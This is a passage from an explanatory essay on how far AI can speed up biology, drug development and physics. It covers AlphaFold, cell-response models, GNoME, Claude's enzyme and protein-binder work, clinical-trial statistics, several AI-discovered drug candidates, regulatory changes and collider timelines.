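- There are enough data to learn what that space looks like, or a simulator that can generate more. Ideally there are both.
- There is a clear objective, meaning a number to make as large or as small as possible, such as the score in a game.

An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, so no computer could check them all. A model trained on enough known proteins can limit the search to the few plausible shapes. Almost every problem in biology has too many possibilities to check, but far fewer have enough data and a clear objective.

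### Protein structure

Protein structure meets all three conditions, mainly because biologists had spent decades working out shapes with X-rays and electron microscopes. They put their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold's developers had about 150,000 known structures, which Hassabis calls "just about enough data". Kohli (2026), who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind, says in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that a single structure could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, 150,000 structures would have cost $15 billion, and it is hard to imagine an AI company paying that for training data.

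The AlphaFold team found two ways to learn more from the archive. They compared each protein with its relatives in other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so related sequences give clues to its shape. Cheap DNA sequencing had supplied millions of these sequences. The team also used the system to predict about 350,000 more structures, then retrained it on the predictions with the highest confidence scores.

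Biologists also had a good way to test predictions. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have collected protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. They give contestants only the amino acid sequences and compare the predicted shapes with the real ones. Because the structures are unpublished, contestants can't tune their models to them. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 but was too inaccurate to be useful, Kohli writes, and a redesigned version reached atomic accuracy in 2020.

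DeepMind then released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Kohli reports that over three million scientists have used them. It is harder to find out what those scientists achieved. Agrawal and colleagues cite two studies. Cavalli (2024) found that after AlphaFold arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. Kim (2025) found that such tools speed up work in areas with plenty of data, but may not help people explore areas with little data unless researchers deliberately steer them there.

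Cavalli's result fits Jones's model of bottlenecks, in which the remaining steps become more valuable once one step becomes very easy. The Innovation Growth Lab found, in an analysis that DeepMind has publicised, that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This may be because productive laboratories adopted it sooner. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole increase, the acceleration factor for experimental structures is about 1.4, while predicting a structure now takes seconds instead of the months or years needed to determine one in the laboratory.

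AlphaFold has also made new kinds of search possible. Biologists usually look for new enzymes by searching databases for amino acid sequences similar to those of known enzymes. This misses distant relatives whose sequences have diverged but whose shapes remain similar. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Jennifer Doudna's laboratory combined AlphaFold2 structures with older software to find previously unknown Cas13 enzymes, which belong to the CRISPR family.

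General AI models can now use these tools without much help. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. Protein engineers have historically needed months per target. Claude chose where to bind, ran existing design and folding software and screened the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (2026). Two outside laboratories found working binders for 14 of the 15 targets. One mode used up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia chip time within 48 hours, or about 260 chips running non-stop. The old structures in the archive are therefore still leading to new results six years after AlphaFold's breakthrough.

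### Predicting how a cell responds

AI has had much less success at predicting how a whole cell responds to a change. For example, the biologist who disables *Pex19* in a macrophage would like to know in advance which of the cell's about 20,000 genes will become more or less active. A model that could predict this reliably would save weeks of work on each edit.

To learn how cells respond to changes, a model needs perturbation data. Biologists collect these data by disabling a gene, increasing a gene's activity or adding a drug, and then measuring the activity of thousands of genes in each of many single cells. Most single-cell data come from undisturbed cells. Those data show which genes tend to be active together, but usually can't show which gene is driving the others.

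Perturbation data are also hard to pool. A protein usually folds into much the same shape whichever laboratory measures it, so structures from thousands of laboratories can form one dataset. But a cell's response to a perturbation depends on the cell's type, the dose, the timing and how the laboratory handled the cell. The usual way to measure the response also destroys the cell, so biologists cannot measure the same cell before and after the perturbation.

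In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods. Five of the models had been pretrained on large collections of single-cell data. One test used leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used to predict the results for the remaining pairs.

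The simplest serious alternative to the deep-learning models multiplied the two genes' separate effects. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, this method predicts a sixfold rise when both are turned up. Every deep-learning model made larger errors than this method did.

The three researchers also tested the models on genes that nobody had changed in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a guess that every change has the average effect. The linear model improved when it used other perturbation data, but data from undisturbed cells helped very little. This suggests that the main shortage was of perturbation data.

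Miller and colleagues, at the company Shift Bioscience, defended the deep-learning models later in 2025. They argued that several common scores barely separate good predictions from useless ones, and that deep-learning models do win on better scores. A score could mislead because, if a change affects 200 of 20,000 genes, a model that predicts no change is correct for 99% of them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, also reported in 2025 that its State model beat simple methods after training on more than 100 million perturbed cells.

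These replies make it plausible that the models will improve with more data. But researchers disagree about which score a good model of cell response should maximise, so the field does not yet have a clear objective. Protein researchers had decades of blind tests to settle such questions, but the Arc Institute started a similar contest for cell models only in 2025.

Biologists can fix part of the data shortage by paying for more experiments. Measuring 100 cells for each of 20,000 disabled genes takes 2 million cells, which a well-funded laboratory can manage. But there are about 200 million pairs of genes, and measuring 100 cells for each pair would take 20 billion cells, for only one cell type at one moment. For combinations, biologists therefore need a model that can generalise from a small sample, and the simple method performed best at that task.

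Hassabis has wanted to build a virtual cell for over twenty years. It would let biologists explore ideas on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory, and save real experiments for checking the results. AlphaFold 3 models interactions between pairs of biological molecules, but a cell depends on cascades of interactions among many molecules at once. He suggests modelling one pathway next and then perhaps a yeast cell, which leaves the virtual cell several steps away.

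Biologists could benefit from AI long before it can predict everything a cell will do, because choosing worthwhile genes to test next is much easier. The *Biology-in-the-loop* study of CRISPR screens found that a specially trained model making these choices learned a good deal from each round of results.

### Crystals from simulated data

In materials science, researchers can calculate much of their training data. A computer can estimate a crystal's energy by approximately solving the equations of quantum mechanics, which describe how atoms bond. Researchers count a crystal as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other known materials. Each calculation is slow, so checking millions of crystals this way would take a great deal of computing time.

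Google DeepMind's GNoME, announced in 2023, is a surrogate model, a trained model that quickly approximates the output of a slow simulation or experiment. According to Kohli, it learned from about 20,000 stable materials that experimenters had found and another 28,000 from earlier calculations. GNoME then picked promising new crystals, the slow calculation checked them, and the results went back into its training. After six rounds, over 80% of its picks passed, up from less than 6% at the start.

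GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including 380,000 that its developers considered the most stable. Kohli equates this to 800 years of scientific progress. His comparison implies that older methods yielded 475 stable crystals a year, and it treats a predicted crystal as equal to one that somebody has made. The 800-year figure is best read as a measure of how much GNoME sped up output.

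The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The calculations also assumed perfectly ordered crystals, the same assumption that undermined the A-Lab's claims to have made new materials.

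GNoME's developers reported in 2023 that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That is only 0.2% of the 380,000, but nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the figure is weak evidence of how many predictions are right. Kohli now writes that scientists still have to make and test the most promising candidates. DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain, so it evidently thinks the field needs real experiments next.

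A search for materials that capture carbon dioxide ran into similar trouble. Agrawal and colleagues describe how scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech trained a model on 40 million quantum simulations and used it to screen metal-organic frameworks, which are crystals full of tiny cavities. Critics questioned whether the chosen frameworks would bind carbon dioxide well enough, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". Andrew Medford of Georgia Tech replied that the team had meant to try out new techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively.

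A model trained on simulations inherits their errors, and its simulated data cover only the properties that someone has simulated. Stability gave GNoME a clear objective, but it is only the first requirement for the materials people want, such as ones that make better batteries or solar panels. Biologists are worse off because living cells are much harder to simulate than crystals.

### What DNA databases can still yield

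Biologists have far more DNA data than they have had time to examine. The databases hold billions of protein sequences and double every four years, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Standard software sorts the sequences by features chosen beforehand, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to look for. Experts can spot them, but can't read billions of sequences.

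In September 2026 Anthropic reported the results of having Claude do the reading. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, puts the number of agents at around 950. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that they searched for 21 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person working full-time.

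The agents looked at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and at the genes around them. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. One came from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its enzyme gene was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Yoon and colleagues say Claude noticed the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. They named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

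Other researchers had already catalogued the enzyme, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. The system, called ART, attracted so much interest because the few other systems with such features are all programmable, as CRISPR is. Laboratory data showed that the virus carrying it makes a lot of RNA from the repeats during an infection. Nobody yet knows what ART does, just as nobody knew what CRISPR did when its repeats were first reported in 1987.

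Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed Anthropic's account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished research with Claude while using it. Mestre told Hunt that Anthropic had reported "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replies in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

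The dispute affects who deserves the credit and how much Claude did by itself, but hardly affects whether old databases contain undiscovered systems. If anything, a second team finding the same thing makes it more certain that they do. Researchers at MIT had also found a family of systems with CRISPR-like repeats, called TIGR-Tas, by searching databases themselves. The McGovern Institute reports that they identified more than 20,000 of the family's proteins and used a protein language model to sort their results. So people were already making such discoveries, and AI may mainly make them more frequent.

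Mestre's four years and Claude's 21 hours cover different amounts of work, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is over a thousand times faster. The Copenhagen team did much more in four years than notice a pattern, and Anthropic had been preparing since the spring, when it formed its research group. Both teams now have to find out what ART does, which is equally slow work for both, and at Anthropic human scientists do all of that laboratory work.

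The search also met only two of Hassabis's conditions. It had a huge search space and plenty of data, but no number to maximise, because nobody can write a formula for "interesting". His conditions describe specialised systems such as AlphaFold. A general model can apparently use some judgment about what is worth investigating, so it could search many databases for which nobody could define an objective. One discovery of unknown importance is weak evidence for this, and knowing how many of the other 19 candidates are real would be better evidence.

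AI agents can also have trouble retrieving data that already exist. Anthropic describes a test in which several agents had to retrieve sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models did not consistently get a dataset accurate enough to use. With a simple retrieval program called gget virus, their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This kind of problem is easier to fix than a shortage of experiments.

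### Which parts of biology are data-rich

| | Clear objective | Enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes, match the measured shape | Yes, about 150,000 structures |
| New systems in DNA databases | No | Yes, billions of sequences |
| A cell's response to one change | Disputed | For some cell types |
| A cell's response to several changes | Disputed | No |
| Stable crystals, for comparison | Yes, low energy | Yes, mostly simulated |

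Biology is rich in data where measurements are cheap or have a long history, and mean the same thing in every laboratory, as with DNA sequences and protein structures. Kohli describes newer models, such as AlphaGenome, that predict how a small change in DNA affects gene activity, so the data-rich area is expanding from molecules toward cells.

Neuroscience has much less of the data AI needs. Kohli cites a 2024 project in which researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice. The images took up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and showed over 150 million connections between cells. A whole brain is about a million times larger. Even a complete map would show only one brain at one moment, but not its activity.

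Biology and physics both have large data archives, including those used by weather forecasters and collider physicists, while robot engineers have much less to draw on. Biology also benefits because researchers can afford to create many of the datasets it lacks. In one well-known case, researchers at MIT tested only 2,335 molecules to see whether they stopped bacteria growing, then trained a model on the results. The model searched a large digital library of molecules and picked out halicin, an abandoned diabetes drug that turned out to kill drug-resistant bacteria. The team didn't need an existing archive because the test was quick enough to run thousands of times.

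Data on people are the hardest to get. UK Biobank has followed half a million volunteers since it began recruiting in 2006, and AI can search its records for patterns in who becomes ill. Like the data on undisturbed cells, these records mostly show what happened without an experiment. Researchers can use them to find signs that a certain protein causes heart disease, but not to establish what a new drug against that protein would do.

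## Whether biological discoveries reach patients faster

Clinical trials, in which researchers test what a new drug does in people, take up most of the time needed to make a medicine. Even if AI found promising drugs ten times as fast, patients might not notice a difference for years.

### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. If it looks safe and useful, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to try it in people.

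The drug then goes through three phases of trials. The times and success rates below come from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, and cover 2011 to 2020. The numbers of participants come from the FDA.

| Stage | Main question | People | Average time (years) | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | Up to several hundred | 3.6 | 29% |
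| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 1.3 | 91% |

A drug entering phase 1 therefore had a 7.9% chance of approval, and the whole path took 10.5 years on average. The chance was down to 6.7% in data for 2014 to 2023, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

Patients take the drug for only part of the time a clinical trial stage lasts. The FDA says a phase 1 trial takes several months, but the average phase 1 stage lasts more than two years. Companies presumably spend much of the extra time planning, recruiting, analysing results and raising money. AI could shorten some of that work without any change in biology.

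Most drug candidates fail because they don't work or they cause harm. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of published figures and found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials failed. They attributed 77% of failures to biology, meaning safety, effectiveness or how the body handles the drug. Several work for groups that oppose animal testing or for companies that sell alternatives, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict poorly. But they counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, so the true biological share could be higher.

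Better predictions would raise the number of new medicines much more than they would shorten the wait for each one. If every drug that entered phase 1 succeeded, the same number of candidates would yield about 13 times as many medicines, but each would still take ten years at the present pace. Companies would also have to run almost seven times as many phase 3 trials, which are the expensive ones, because only 15% of candidates now reach phase 3.

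### Eroom's law

Drug companies' tools have improved enormously before. Yet *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* recounts that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

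Jack Scannell and three co-authors, who named it in 2012, proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators tighten the rules after each disaster and rarely loosen them. After thalidomide, for example, a 1962 US law made companies prove that their drugs work.
- Companies tended to add staff and money without much regard to what they got back.
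- Companies put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, and moved away from older methods that looked at effects in whole animals.

The last cause is a reason to doubt that AI will help mainly by producing more candidates. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug discovery as a series of imperfect filters. They found that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in people could help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

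Eroom's law measures progress per dollar, so it doesn't show that medicines arrive more slowly each year. The decline also stopped around 2010. One likely reason is that companies learned to use evidence from human genetics to choose better targets. A 2024 analysis in *Nature* found that drugs with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without it. AI could plausibly do well at choosing targets.

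### Weak drugs and large trials

Amodei disagrees with people who think clinical trials will make progress in biology and medicine slower than he forecasts. He expects AI to produce drugs that work much better, and their trials to be much quicker. He agrees that bureaucracy slows trials down, but thinks much of the delay comes from evaluating drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

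The statistics support him on the size of trials. Suppose researchers give a drug to one group (or arm) and a placebo to another, then compare the averages. For the usual standards of evidence:

patients per arm ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. If patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points and the drug lowers it by 2, d is 0.2 and the trial needs about 400 patients per arm. If the drug lowers it by 8 points, four times as much, d is 0.8 and the trial needs 25 patients per arm, a sixteenth as many.

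But each patient still has to take the drug for long enough to see what it does. Suppose hospitals can recruit 20 patients a month for either trial:

| Follow-up per patient | Weak drug, 800 patients (months) | Strong drug, 50 patients (months) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 43 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 1 year | 52 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 100 | 62.5 | 1.6 |

So Amodei's argument works well for diseases that respond within weeks, and poorly for those that take years.

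Safety testing also limits how small a trial can be. However well a drug works, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000. Regulators may accept not knowing about such side effects when a disease is fatal and has no treatment, but they are much less likely to accept it for a pill that millions of fairly healthy people would take for decades.

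Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies to an interview in which Amodei speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year. Teslo thinks Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. The main example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict so well which drugs will work that 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Researchers have to wait for people to break bones, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

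This is a good argument against the idea that trials become a formality once drugs are likely to succeed, but a weaker one against Amodei's point, which is about how strongly drugs work. If 3% of the comparison group break a bone during the trial, researchers need about 4,800 people per arm to test a drug that prevents 30% of those fractures, but about 480 for one that prevents 80%. A much better osteoporosis drug would therefore be far cheaper to test, though the trial might still last years.

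Teslo also points out that AI needs data from people before it can design drugs that are almost certain to work, since animal and cell data predict human results poorly. Small early trials supply that data, so the pace of these trials limits how quickly AI's predictions improve. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator before they start. People in the industry told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

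### Ageing

Amodei thinks AI-accelerated medicine might double the human lifespan, though he recognises that ageing "plays out over decades". How much this slows testing depends on the drug. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a drug halved that rate as soon as people started taking it, a one-year trial with about 2,300 people per arm would detect the effect. But a direct test of a drug that people must take from the age of 40 to be healthier at 80 would take 40 years.

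The usual way to avoid a long wait for trial results is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Doctors already accept blood pressure drugs without waiting to see whether they prevent strokes. Amodei hopes for measurements of biological ageing that could be used in the same way, provided they stay reliable when researchers design drugs specifically to improve them.

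A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo. AI could find thousands of signals in blood that track age, but before researchers can use one as a surrogate for survival, a full-length trial has to show that changing it makes people live longer.

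### Why COVID-19 vaccines were so fast

Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months. He thinks two months would have been possible.

Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, so an AI that designed it instantly would have shortened the process by only two days.

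Researchers could work that fast because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses and mRNA. They already knew which viral protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. Companies also overlapped steps they normally take one after another, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which removed the financial risk of hurrying.

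The COVID-19 vaccine trials were quick because the vaccines worked extremely well and the disease was widespread. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people. By their final analysis in November, 170 had caught the disease, of whom 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. If the disease had been ten times rarer, they would have needed about ten times as many volunteers, or ten times as long, to see as many cases.

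The vaccines support Amodei's claim that strong effects make trials faster, but they are a poor guide to most medicines. Few diseases infect enough people in three months to give a trial a clear result, and governments rarely pay to remove every other delay.

Amodei adds that people generally use medicines once they exist, unlike some other technologies. That is broadly true in rich countries, but less so worldwide. Drugs that cure more than 95% of hepatitis C patients have been available since about 2014, yet the World Health Organization estimated that only a fifth of infected people worldwide had been treated by 2022. Many didn't know they were infected, and others couldn't get or afford the drugs.

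### Rentosertib

Regulators have not yet approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The best-known candidate is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team went from target to a candidate ready for safety testing in about 18 months, then tested it in 78 healthy people.

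Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes the phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The researchers measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This volume rose by 98.4 ml on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

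That is encouraging, since existing drugs only slow the decline. But the two intervals overlap, and the difference, roughly calculated from them, is 119 ml, with a range from just below zero to about 240 ml. Even if the drug works that well, the trial would have needed about 37 patients per arm under the sample-size rule, and it had 17 or 18. The highest dose also looked best of the three, and singling out the best of three results makes a lucky one more likely.

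Insilico calls the rate of serious adverse events low. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that 7 of the 18 patients on the highest dose had a serious adverse event, compared with 3 of 17 on placebo. With so few patients, this difference could also be due to chance. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

A drug from another AI company, Recursion, shows why this caution is warranted. REC-994, which was meant to treat a disease of blood vessels in the brain, showed promising trends on brain scans after a year. The trends did not hold up when patients took it for longer, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

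The rentosertib timetable is better evidence about speed than the lung measurements are. Each patient took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial ran from June 2023 to August 2024, mainly because recruiting took nine months. The first phase 3 patient was not dosed until September 2026. That trial will follow about 320 patients for a year each, and its registry entry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. If approval follows in 2030, rentosertib will have spent about eight years in trials and review, compared with the average of 10.5.

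Insilico says it now takes 13 months on average to reach a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. That makes this early stage about three times as fast. But a new drug takes about 13 years in total, so saving about two years speeds up the whole process by a factor of about 1.2.

### Success rates so far

One drug cannot show whether AI picks better candidates in general. The most quoted figures come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that about 90% of those that finished phase 1 succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% historically. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is no better than usual.

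The phase 2 success rate is based on ten molecules, four of which succeeded. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI.

The phase 1 figure may overstate AI's benefit. Andreas Bender, a drug-discovery researcher, and co-authors point out that most of these projects worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely with or without AI. Phase 1 also mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug. Chemists can use AI to avoid molecules that are toxic or break down too quickly, even if they don't know whether the target matters in the disease. If the advantage is real and success rates in later phases stay the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from 7.9% to about 14%, which would be very valuable even though most drugs would still fail.

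Some AI-discovered drugs still fail. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a candidate Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial.

### Zasocitinib

The strongest trial results of 2026 came from zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda now owns. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 12% on placebo and 31% on apremilast, an older pill. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports a later trial against deucravacitinib, a drug with the same target. In that trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9%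 on deucravacitinib.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mix of physics simulation and machine learning, but the target was already known. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". At most, zasocitinib shows that computation can help find a better molecule for a target biologists already trust. Rentosertib is the harder test of AI, because AI also chose its target.

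Zasocitinib is also a good test of Amodei's argument, because it works so well. With 70% of patients responding on the drug and 12% on placebo, fewer than ten patients per arm would be enough to show that it works. Takeda enrolled 1,801 because it also had to compare the drug with an existing one, find out whether the effect lasts, and look for harms. Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and under 1% on placebo, a difference that a trial of 20 people would almost certainly have missed.

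Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Seven years is quick for a new drug, but much longer than the roughly one year that Amodei considers possible for a drug that works really well.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Some of the remaining delay comes from rules that regulators have begun to change. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs of national priority, which aim to cut its review from 10–12 months to one or two. In February 2026 FDA leaders wrote that one large trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, where the agency had usually asked for two trials. Dropping the second trial saves a lot of money but often not as much time, because companies tend to run the two side by side, as Takeda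 did.

Two other changes shorten the trials themselves. In December 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs, so companies can measure bone density after two years instead of waiting for fractures. Researchers had worked towards this for 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque process, none of which is a shortage of scientific ability. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which let researchers count earlier evidence towards a new trial's result and so recruit fewer patients.

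The FDA has gone further for very rare genetic diseases. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that they and their collaborators had made for his mutation in about six months. Mutations this rare affect too few people for a large randomised trial, so that November the agency outlined a way to approve such custom therapies based on a few patients, if the biology is clear and the patients improve.

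Outside the United States, the changes mostly concern how soon a trial can start. China introduced a 30-working-day review for some trials in September 2025. British rules that took effect in April 2026 combine the regulator's review with the ethics review.

If all this goes well and AI designs much stronger drugs, a company might spend a year on discovery and animal tests, six months on phase 1, a year on phase 2, 18 months on phase 3 and three months on review. That comes to just over four years, about three times as fast as now. Amodei's 5 to 10 years would leave time for one or two such attempts in a row, with many drugs in development at once. At the present pace, a drug that entered phase 1 at the start of those ten years would, on average, not yet be approved at the end. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds would not fit either timetable without a surrogate that regulators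 trust, because most of those people would not develop the disease for another 15 or 20 years.

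## Whether physics is short of ideas or of measurements

Most physicists never use a collider, and what they wait for varies widely. Yet the usual reason for thinking that AI will do less for physics than for biology is that some particle physicists wait longer for a collider than the ten years or so that drug developers wait to learn whether a medicine works.

| Kind of physics | Example | What researchers wait for | Typical wait |
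|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Predicting how particles scatter | An idea or a calculation | Hours to decades |
| Small experiments | Cooling a cloud of atoms with lasers | A run of the apparatus | Seconds to months |
| Observation | Studying an exploding star | The event, and telescope time | Days to decades |
| Large facilities | Colliding protons | The machine | Years to decades |

Theorists are mostly short of ideas, and the other three groups are mostly short of measurements. AI can supply ideas much more easily than measurements, so theory should speed up most and colliders least. Three famous discoveries suggest this is roughly right, although theorists depend on measurements more than it implies.

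### Mercury, gravitational waves and the Higgs boson

Mercury's orbit slowly rotates around the Sun, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it does so faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Later astronomers put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, or one degree in about 8,400 years. Astronomers had the measurement for 56 years before anyone had the right idea to explain it. In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated the same figure from his general theory of relativity.

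A far better theorist could probably have removed only part of that delay. Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, a sensible guess because he had predicted Neptune the same way in 1846. Astronomers then spent decades looking for the planet he blamed. Einstein also built on special relativity, which dates from 1905 and grew out of work on light and electricity that physicists mostly did after 1859.

Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, in 1916, and physicists first detected one in September 2015. Part of the delay came from theory, as physicists argued into the 1950s about whether the waves carry energy. After that, they mainly lacked a sensitive enough instrument. The wave they detected changed the length of a 4-kilometre detector arm by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few thousandths of the width of a proton. LIGO, the American observatory that found it, had run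 from 2002 to 2010 without detecting any waves, but after an upgrade it detected this one before its first official run began.

Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at the LHC announced its discovery in July 2012 (CERN, 2026). Theory did not predict the particle's mass, so nobody knew how powerful a collider they would need to find it. Even the LHC makes a Higgs boson in only about one of every few billion collisions. In 1993, the US Congress cancelled a more powerful collider, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, partly because of its cost. The particle physicist Canelli (2026) writes in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that this collider would probably have found the Higgs years earlier.

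Physicists today still have unexplained observations, although Agrawal and colleagues call physics "anomaly-sparse". Canelli lists dark matter and the fact that the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. But Mercury's orbit gave theorists an exact number to match, while dark matter leaves them far more freedom. The candidates they have proposed span more than 80 powers of ten in mass. AI could easily propose more, but physicists need new measurements to rule candidates out.

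### Collider schedules

The next large batch of collider data will come from the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade of the present machine. It should produce collisions at up to ten times the LHC's original design rate.

In May 2026 CERN's council named the FCC-ee as its preferred successor to the Large Hadron Collider. The machine would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, in a ring 91 kilometres around. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost at 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion), which CERN has yet to raise.

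| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| By 2028 | CERN's council decides whether to build the FCC-ee |
| June 2030 | The High-Luminosity LHC starts |
| Early 2030s | Construction of the new ring starts |
| 2038 to 2046 | Engineers install the new machine |
| 2041 | The LHC shuts down for good |
| Mid to late 2040s | The FCC-ee starts |
| 2070s | A proton collider starts in the same ring |

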